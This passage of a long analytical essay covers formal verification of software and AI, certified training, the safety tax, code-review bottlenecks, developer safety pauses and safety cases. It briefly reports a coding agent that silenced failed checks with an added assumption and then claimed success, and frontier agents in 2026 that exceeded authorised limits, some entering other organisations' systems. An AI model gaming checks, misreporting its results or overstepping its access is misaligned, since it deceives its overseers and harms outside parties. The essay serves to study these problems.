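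| Agent program and model | Framework | Proofs accepted, out of 100 | Accepted under stricter rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (very high effort) | no | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (very high effort) | yes | 100 | 96 | $111 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (low effort) | no | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (low effort) | yes | 100 | 88 | $62 |
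| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol (low effort) | no | 67 | 61 | $45 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol (low effort) | yes | 70 | 65 | $33 |

An earlier published result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 65. The stricter rules reject proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions, including theorems that the original projects never finished proving, so some of those rejections aren't the model's fault. Lwin didn't run the other 400 tasks, so the full benchmark may be harder. The frameworks blocked access to the original proofs during the test, but they could have been in the models' training data. Even so, 62 cents is a very low price for a proof that might have taken an expert hours.

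VeriSoftBench supplies the theorem and tests only the proof. A benchmark that Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published in September 2025 gives the model a formal specification and requires it to write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. On more than 12,000 specifications, the models of the time succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language in which a solver fills in much of the proof, 44% in Rust with the Verus tool, and 27% in Lean. Those scores predate every model in the table above and are probably far too low for current ones. The benchmark doesn't test whether models can write the specification.

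An agent can therefore do well at both tasks without having to decide what is worth proving. In one of Lean's own showpieces, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean without human help, and its version passed the library's tests. The AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This theorem is useful, but a program that didn't compress anything would also satisfy it, so the tests have to show that the files get smaller.

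### What is still expensive

DeepMind's team reached the same conclusion from a much larger project, in which most of their effort went into specifications. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, they write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company's staff also spent most of their time on statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. It says that verifying a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean, which is still much easier than checking every argument by hand.

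Cryptography is unusually favourable here because standards bodies publish exact descriptions of what encryption methods should do. Ho and colleagues copied each standard they used into Lean, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer could compare the two side by side. The standards came with official test cases, and the researchers proved further facts about their specifications, such as that decryption undoes encryption. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes similar work for the Ethereum Foundation, where the mathematical targets also came from existing specification libraries.

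The firm has no published standard for paying invoices. The proofs for a payment gate with 20 rules might cost about $12, at 62 cents each. If an accountant paid $50 an hour spent half a day working out each rule and trying it on old invoices, that would cost another $4,000. Before AI, the proofs might well have cost more than the accountant. Now cheaper proofs would save the firm almost nothing.

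Describing a system's surroundings has become easier only where someone has already documented them. DeepMind's agents could write a formal model of an AArch64 processor because its designer, Arm, publishes thorough manuals. An agent could also draft a model of how fraudsters behave, but Lean can't check that model against what fraudsters really do, so the firm would have to.

### Doubts about wider use

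Even if AI makes proofs easier to produce, they may remain a speciality of cryptographers and compiler writers. In *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the Signal result, but some readers of his security blog were doubtful. One asked who would read six million lines of Lean. Lean checks the proofs, so people only need to read the 26,000 trusted lines, but the objection still applies to those. Another reader expected the real difficulty to be complete applications and large codebases. A third pointed out that strong encryption can be harmful if the phone itself is insecure, because people then trust it too much.

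DeepMind says that applying the method to large bodies of code needs more development, and Google hasn't said whether it will offer verification as a product. Part of the difficulty is in the proof assistants. Lean's slides describe a simple test in which a program repeats the same two steps many times. With the standard machinery, processing time grew faster than the program's length, a problem that better language models alone would not have fixed. The developers had to build a new framework to make the time grow in proportion to the length, and they say that verifying something as large as Signal would otherwise be too slow.

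The tools also cover only some kinds of code. Aeneas doesn't support concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at once, so people have to write models by hand for functions that use it. Despite its proof, the firm's spending gate allowed overspending when two copies handled requests at the same time. Ordinary business software constantly handles requests this way. Engineers can also be reluctant to adopt verification tools. According to Ho and colleagues, earlier tools generated code of their own, and product teams worried that they could never maintain it. The SymCrypt researchers therefore set out to verify the code that engineers had already written.

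The need for expertise is another limit, though perhaps a temporary one. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complicated proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. Lwin's results suggest that newer models need less help with single theorems, but they may still need it for larger proofs. In Lwin's study, GPT-6 Astra completed a 28,600-line proof with strategic guidance from an operator.

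It might not matter much if most software is never proved correct. Tom's Hardware calls proving all the world's software a questionable use of resources, which seems right. A firm that verifies its payment gate doesn't need to verify its holiday calendar, as long as the calendar can't send money.

### Proofs about software and the AI that writes it

Gemini Carbon wrote millions of lines of valid proof about Signal, but none of the theorems is about the model itself. The proofs would be just as valid if the model were careless or dishonest, so they are no evidence that anyone should trust it with other work.

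The invoice agent might write the spending gate and prove it correct in an afternoon, then pay a forged $900 bill the next morning. To rule that out, the firm would need a formal definition of a forged bill and a proof about a neural network thousands of times larger than any that verifiers have handled. AI that is good at finding proofs doesn't supply the definition. It might help with the proof about the network, perhaps by finding shorter arguments like those Gross and his colleagues constructed for their tiny models, but none of the projects described here attempted that.

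The firm could avoid part of the problem by having the agent write an ordinary program that matches invoices to orders and deliveries. The firm could then verify that program and run it without the agent. This would work for most invoices, but the agent would still handle disputes, unusual contracts and emails from suppliers, which are the tasks the firm wanted a language model for.

Even the process of producing proofs depends somewhat on how the AI behaves. Philipp cites one coding agent that silenced failed checks by adding an assumption and then reported success. To prevent this, his system blocks agents from editing specifications that people have approved, and a separate agent reruns every check. But the tools that enforce these rules run under the same user account as the agents, and he acknowledges that they wouldn't stop an agent that deliberately disabled them.

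## Does verification slow progress in capability?

Making proofs easier to produce addresses only some of the concerns a developer might have about verification. Training a network so that a verifier can handle it may make it less accurate. Engineers may spend their time checking instead of building, finished work may wait for a reviewer, and a company may delay releasing a model until it knows more about it. Researchers have measured some aspects of each of these problems, but their measurements are often only loosely related to verification, and nobody can combine them into a single total.

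### Accuracy lost to provable robustness

Verifiers struggle with ordinary networks partly because their limits on what each unit can output get looser from layer to layer. Certified training tries to prevent this while the network is still learning. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain it with two bounds. For every training image there is some small change that increases the network's error, or loss, the most. Finding that worst change exactly is usually too expensive, but the loss it causes lies between two numbers that are easier to compute:

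*L*(attack) ≤ *L*(worst case) ≤ *L*(interval).

The lower bound on a network's worst-case loss is the loss on the worst input change that an automated attack finds. The upper bound comes from interval arithmetic, so it is often too high. Training against attacks produces a fairly accurate network that is hard to verify, while training on the interval bound produces one that verifiers can check but that is often less accurate.

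The second kind of training penalises wide intervals. For the tiny network discussed earlier, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), interval arithmetic gave an output range of 0 to 0.8, although the true range was 0.2 to 0.6. The training would push this network towards something like ReLU(2*x*₂), which gives the same outputs on those inputs and for which interval arithmetic gives the exact range, so the network loses no accuracy. On a harder task, the features that make a network accurate may have no equivalent with tight intervals, in which case the training discards some of them.

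Recent methods therefore minimise a weighted sum, (1 − *α*) × *L*(attack) + *α* × *L*(interval), in which a larger *α* makes the network easier to certify. Melis and colleagues replace the first term with one that trains the network to give the same answers on altered images as a teacher network gives on the clean originals. The teacher has already been trained to resist attacks. In a like-for-like comparison, networks trained this way could be certified on up to 5.4 percentage points more images than networks trained with another teacher-based method. They also cite the surprising finding that more precise bounds lead to worse training, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise.

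Certifying a model seems to lower its accuracy by about ten points. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a certified model that classifies 85.4% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. For medium-sized changes to the images, it could certify a correct answer on only 44.3%. Ordinary networks have scored above 95% on CIFAR-10 for years, but they are different networks trained in different ways, so the gap is only a rough guide.

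The loss of accuracy from making models certifiable also seems to be shrinking. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports a method that beat earlier ones on CIFAR-10 by 1.76 points in ordinary accuracy and 0.92 points in certified accuracy, though it needed more computation. If both can rise together, some of the lost accuracy came from the training methods rather than from certification itself.

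None of this gives a figure for frontier language models, which nobody can yet verify. The firm with the invoice agent can instead rely on its spending gate. The gate doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't make the model any worse at reading invoices.

### Accuracy lost to safety training

Language models lose some ability when developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

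Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the training data had a long chain of reasoning before each refusal, and the other had the same short thought before every refusal. The accuracy figures below are averages over three tests in mathematics and science.

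| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful questions given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with one short thought | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The thousand examples all contained the same brief thought, which may have taught the model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse.

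The model trained with long refusals lost 7 points and the other lost 31, but the two aren't equally safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. The table doesn't show which method is better by that standard, because nobody trained the model with long refusals until it was as safe as the other one. Results also vary across models. With long refusals, one built on DeepSeek's work lost a point on the science test, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer.

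Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. Some of the later methods are fairly simple. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one group froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while it trained the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to a model's original training data, which appeared to have only a marginal effect on general ability.

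A more basic problem with using these figures against verification is that safety training isn't verification. A developer can train a model to refuse and never check whether it does, or check a model thoroughly without retraining it. The tax comes from making a system meet a requirement. Verification adds to it only when it reveals a failure that the developer would otherwise have ignored, and it's hard to call money spent on that wasted.

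### Half the time on a chip

Chip designers have the longest record of large-scale verification. A mistake in a chip can't be patched like a mistake in a program, so engineers simulate designs, test them on special hardware and prove some of their properties before sending them to the factory. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants conducted with the Wilson Research Group, found that verification took up roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule.

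All that effort doesn't guarantee a working chip. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), his post announcing the survey results, Harry Foster of Siemens reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first version back from the factory was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024, which Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described as the lowest in two decades. SemiWiki gives 24% for the 2022 survey, but the organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so only the 2024 and 2026 figures are properly comparable.

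For most of the past 20 years, the chip industry looked like good evidence that verification could keep pace with capability. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that designs grew larger every year over that period, while methods improved and first-silicon success stayed fairly stable. The new figures challenge that evidence. The paper suggests that failures now come increasingly from interactions between hardware, software, power and security, so a chip can fail even when each block is correct and every formal proof succeeds. This closely parallels Dickson's worry about proofs and the real world, in an industry that builds both the chip and the model of it.

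The survey doesn't establish a cause, as Siemens acknowledges. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are probably harder to get right than the average chip. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

The survey's "half of project time" also doesn't show how much faster projects would go without verification, because it leaves out the time verification saves. A team that skipped verification would find many of the same bugs later, after paying for a batch of faulty chips and waiting months for the next one. AI might reduce the net time verification takes. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly.

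### When checking costs more than making

AI creates a different problem in office work and ordinary software, where it makes the work much cheaper to do but not much cheaper to check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly in their model, because it depends on people's time and experience. As the gap widens, there are more tasks that machines can do cheaply but people can't afford to check.

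Suppose a payment takes $5 of a clerk's time to prepare and $4 of a colleague's time to check. If an agent can prepare it for five cents, the total falls from $9 to $4.05. Preparation becomes a hundred times cheaper, but a checked payment becomes only 2.2 times cheaper. The firm could save the remaining $4 by dropping the check, and will be especially tempted to if a bank or a supplier bears part of the loss when a payment goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues call this cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality and expect it to make unverified deployment profitable for individual firms while the risk builds up for everyone.

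They also expect skilled checkers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the senior staff it will later need. Verification would then get more expensive just as demand for it rises.

This is a theoretical model, and it assumes that human checking remains the bottleneck. That assumption is weakest where a program can do the checking, as Lean did for the Signal proofs. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI because both may have the same blind spots. This is a good argument against using a second language model as a reviewer, but it doesn't apply to a small proof checker. Their model better describes the checking that people still have to do, such as reading specifications or deciding whether a consultant really worked 40 hours.

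*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when output outgrows the supply of reviewers. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

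By April 2026, an active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 produced before the mandate. That calculation uses the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The researchers cautiously estimate AI's own effect at 1.46 times, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

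| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

So human review didn't stop the company from reaching its target, because the company let much of the work bypass it. At these rates, people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. If the company had insisted on reviewing 89% of them with the same effort, its output could have risen only roughly 2.4-fold instead of 3.1-fold. If it had also insisted on the old share of written comments, the limit would have been about 1.7-fold. These estimates probably overstate the slowdown, since a company with such a rule would have assigned more people to reviewing.

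It's less clear what the company lost by reviewing less. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-written changes. Either much of the earlier reviewing caught little, or these measures miss the damage. The researchers don't favour either explanation, and they warn that their data don't cover incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance than other changes of similar size, but the AI-written changes may have been more complicated. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may gain less.

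AI developers' code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did, though this gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor. But the review rate dropped below 30% for people operating fleets of agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

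### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether extra code becomes finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. With every generation of AI tools combined, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software.

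The comparison is slightly unfair to AI. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding these agents, the increase in code changes is 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which later stages of the work need human effort that AI output can't easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

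*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort that follows, both starting at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by 24%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. With so little substitution, almost all further progress has to come from the human stages.

Reviewing code is one of those stages, but so are testing it, polishing it, deciding when to launch and working out whether anybody wants the product. The study doesn't separate them, so we can't know from it how much of the missing 150 points is due to verification. Its app store data suggest that other things matter a good deal. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use hasn't. A growing share never find even a modest audience, and faster code review wouldn't create demand for them.

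### Weeks of delay at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading developers stopped some of their work on frontier models for safety reasons.

| Developer | What stopped | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold until 28 August |
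| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Announced by 25 September, with no fixed end |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, as reported on 28 September |

Axios reported the two-week pause, and OpenAI gave the restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said it had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, which the company said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Broadly, the companies acted because their agents had gone beyond what people had authorised during training or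 tests, in some cases by getting into other organisations' systems.

These delays are partly due to verification, since a developer that didn't care whether its models were safe could have carried on. But they also happened because the companies had verified too little beforehand. If the companies had been able to show that their agents would stay within bounds, they would have had less reason to stop.

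Despite the delays, frontier progress had not slowed by September 2026 as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

We can infer very little about the pauses from that, though. At 14 points a year, a two-week delay amounts to about half a point, and two editions of Epoch's tables differ by almost that much in their scores for one older model, OpenAI's o1. The index also can't reflect a model that its developer has shelved. GPT-6 Astra came out before the September pause, so any effect of that pause would appear only in later releases. Even then, another company might set the record, which would hide the delay.

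Rapid progress probably also leads to more pauses, because more capable agents are better at getting around their limits. The years with the most pauses could therefore also be the years with the fastest progress, even if every pause slowed development. To measure the effect of the pauses, one would need to know how good OpenAI's models would have been without them, which nobody can observe.

### How automatic checking speeds up training

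Verification can also make AI more capable. Developers now train models on mathematics and programming by a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code on a set of tests.
3. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0.
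4. Training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek trained R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in January 2025, with a version that scores each attempt against the others in its group. The score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on problems the model solves some of the time.

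The great advantage of automatic checking is that it needs no human markers and is often as fast as the model producing the answers. Proof assistants are especially useful because they check every step of a proof, whereas comparing only final answers also rewards lucky guesses.

AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He considers a task easy to check if people agree on what counts as a good answer, and if checks are fast, work on many answers at once, closely track real quality and can show which of two answers is better.

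Recent progress, including the continued exponential growth that METR found on checkable tasks, fits fairly well with the idea that AI improves faster on tasks whose results can be checked. But there are other explanations. The internet contains an enormous amount of code for models to learn from, and AI companies employ many programmers who want help with programming. Benchmarks also mostly consist of checkable tasks, so researchers would notice progress there first even if it were equally fast everywhere.

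If Wei is right, developers have a strong commercial reason to build better checkers, and the supposed conflict between verification and capability partly disappears. But checking one answer doesn't guarantee that the model is reliable. The firm could train its agent on ten years of archived invoices, with a reward for each payment that matches the record. The agent would get better at paying invoices, but the firm still wouldn't know how it would handle the next one, and the agent would also earn rewards for paying any fraudulent bills in the archive that nobody had detected. So this kind of training may widen the gap that worries Catalini and colleagues, because models would improve faster at the checkable parts of a job than at the parts people have to judge.

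Training with verifiable rewards may also reduce the safety tax, the loss of general ability that safety training can cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that first teaches a reasoning model to reason about safety, then trains it on examples of moderate difficulty using several automatic, verifiable rewards. The method aims to make the model safer without reducing its general ability.

### Can a verified system compete?

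The commercial objection to premise 4, that waiting for verification means falling behind competitors, is broader than Hatfield-Dodds's claim. He calls it uncompetitive to build formally verified software *instead of* generally capable AI, because hand-written programs won't outperform machine learning at what it does best. He is happy to use ordinary software where it works better, but he expects that some tasks will still need AI and says that people will have to deal with the risks of using it for those.

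He also doubts that developers could stop at AI that only gives advice or writes software. Someone will turn such a tool into an agent by writing a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it what to do next and carry out its answer. For the invoice firm, a verified program could pay most of the bills, but a competitor whose agent also answers suppliers' emails would offer more.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach "could plausibly" give guarantees while remaining competitive with AI that has none. This claim is weaker than a forecast, and it doesn't really contradict Hatfield-Dodds, because Dalrymple and colleagues don't propose to do without machine learning. They would let a capable AI suggest actions and block those that fail a check. How well such a system competes depends on how many useful actions it blocks. The spending gate blocks hardly any, so a firm that uses it gives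 up almost nothing, but a gate that required proof that no payment was fraudulent would block nearly all payments. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose system of this kind and sold it against ordinary ones, so there is no market evidence on either view.

Chip companies compete fiercely and still spend half their project time on verification, probably because a company that ships a faulty chip pays for much of the damage itself. An AI developer whose agent misdirects a payment may pay nothing, because the loss falls on the customer or the bank. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend making firms liable for such losses. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini doubts that firms under competitive pressure would heed calls to limit AI to assisting people, and would rather change the incentives.

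Anthropic's policy shows how strong that pressure can be. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional version of this pledge, as Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. But six months later it stopped some of its training for several weeks, so competition hasn't made every delay impossible.

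How far verification sets a developer back depends largely on how long it delays release. At Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, a developer that waits a month falls a little over one point behind, which customers might not notice. A developer that waited a year would have released a model in September 2026 that scored about three points above GPT-5. Few companies would accept such a long delay voluntarily, but a legal duty on all of them would at least keep the careful ones from losing customers to the rest.

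## Can structured safety arguments do what proof cannot?

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law couldn't sensibly require developers to do so. It could require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written such arguments for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that AI developers, too, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

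A safety case starts with a top claim, splits it into sub-claims, and supports each with suitable evidence, such as a proof, a test result, a monitoring record or a limit on what the system may do. Mixing evidence is useful because each kind misses something. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for grasping space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements. They analysed the software with the Dafny verifier and monitored the robot as it ran. The monitors caught faults the engineers had introduced on purpose, and the experiments showed that some requirements that looked fine in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

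### A safety case for the invoice agent

Suppose the firm wants to stop reviewing drafts and let the agent run the account. The firm's top claim might be that no single fault will cost more than $120,000 and routine mistakes no more than about $1,000 a month. Three sub-claims support this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The gate releases at most $120,000 a day | The proof by induction | The agent has another route to the bank |
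| At most one payment in 2,000 goes to the wrong payee | 6,000 drafts in a row without a mistake | New invoices differ from old ones, or the clerk missed errors in the drafts |
| A clerk notices any other serious fault at the next daily check | The clerk found 45 of 50 faults that the firm planted | The clerk is rushed, or the real faults are harder to spot |

Writing out the argument can expose a gap that no single piece of evidence would reveal. The gate resets its running total at midnight, but the clerk might do the daily check at 5 p.m. A fault that begins at 6 p.m. could release $120,000 before midnight and another $120,000 before the next check. The firm would lose $240,000 even though all three sub-claims were true. The firm can fix this by making the gate reset only when the clerk signs off the day's payments. The same induction then proves the limit for the whole period between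 checks.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the firm estimates a 1% chance that the sub-claim about the spending limit is false, 5% for the payees and 10% for the daily check. (Treating a 95% statistical bound as a 5% chance of being wrong is loose, but good enough here.) If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three sub-claims hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 85%, which leaves a 15% doubt about the whole even though the firm is at least 90% sure of each part.

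Whether the doubts are independent makes little difference to this calculation. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false must be between 10%, the largest single doubt, and 16%, the total of all three. Independence matters much more in a bigger safety case. With 50 necessary sub-claims, each 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is 61% if the doubts are independent, but could be anywhere from 50% to 99% if they aren't.

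The assumption is most dangerous where one safeguard backs up another. Suppose the agent accepts one forged invoice in 100 and the clerk misses one forgery in ten. Under the assumption, the two rates can be multiplied, so one forgery in 1,000 gets past both. But a forgery good enough to fool the agent is probably better than average. If the clerk misses half of those, one in 200 gets through, which is five times as many. The firm's evidence also depends on the clerk, who judged the 6,000 drafts to be free of mistakes. If there is a type of fraud the clerk can't recognise, the sub-claim about payees and the one about the daily check both fail.

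Two safeguards can be combined without assuming that they fail independently. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, describes a complex system paired with a simple monitor that steps in when the system is about to break a safety rule. In the theory he developed with Bev Littlewood, the chance that the pair fails is at most the complex system's failure rate times the chance that the monitor contains a fault. A monitor with no faults works however strangely the complex system behaves. If the agent tries to break a rule on one payment in 2,000, and the firm is 99% sure that the gate enforces that rule without fault, the combined rate is at most one in 200,000. This works only if the monitor is simple enough to be confident that it has no faults, which rules out a language model or a tired clerk.

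Rushby also shows how evidence about a system's design can support a claim that testing alone can't. Let *p* be the probability that a program has no faults, and *q* the probability that it fails on each use if it does have one. The chance that it survives *n* uses is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so engineers who are 90% sure that a program is free of faults can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail. That isn't good enough for aviation, because among ten types of aircraft, one would probably have a fault. But according to Rushby, when *p* is above 90%, a failure-free record only a tenth as long as the whole period in question keeps the second term well above zero. A new type of aircraft starts with only a few planes, so flight tests can justify the first six months of service, and those months can help to justify the next six.

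This is an advantage over testing alone, but it depends on the 90% confidence. Engineers get that confidence from requirements, design documents and code they can inspect. As Rushby points out, a trained network has none of these, only its training data. The firm could use the formula for its gate, but it would have no basis for a value of *p* for the language model.

### Who asks for safety cases

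On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

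Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives the fullest press account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The documentation has to cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how well the system is contained, and how people monitor it. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required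 a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included regular risk reports. These explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards against them fit together, and assess how much risk remains. They serve much the same purpose as a safety case, but state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. A pilot report from 2025, for example, judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible.

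Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety documents, but requiring audits doesn't set a limit on how often a system may fail. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is legally weaker because it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it risks embarrassment rather than a fine. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

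None of these appears to set a numerical target for reliability. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that would block a run, but the newspaper gives no figures. British nuclear guidance contained an explicit number more than 30 years ago. A target that nobody can measure may be worse than none, but without a target it's hard to tell whether a safety case has succeeded.

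The duties also tend to rise with capability rather than autonomy. Writing on OpenAI's behalf, Lehane calls for mandatory national rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in December that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. They left open who would enforce the thresholds.

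Perplexity is the same whether the invoice agent drafts payments for a clerk or runs the whole account, so a threshold of this kind misses the difference that premise 1 is about. OpenAI's internal practice comes closer to capturing it. At each stage, the company judges whether the safeguards are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what it can reach and do. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, partly because it can't yet rely on their alignment to prevent harm. Restricting access this way lets a developer make a more modest top claim, which weaker evidence can support.

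### Finding what one hopes to find

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. The invoice firm faces the same problem if the manager who promised to save three clerks' wages also writes the safety case, because that manager may treat 6,000 clean drafts as enough evidence.

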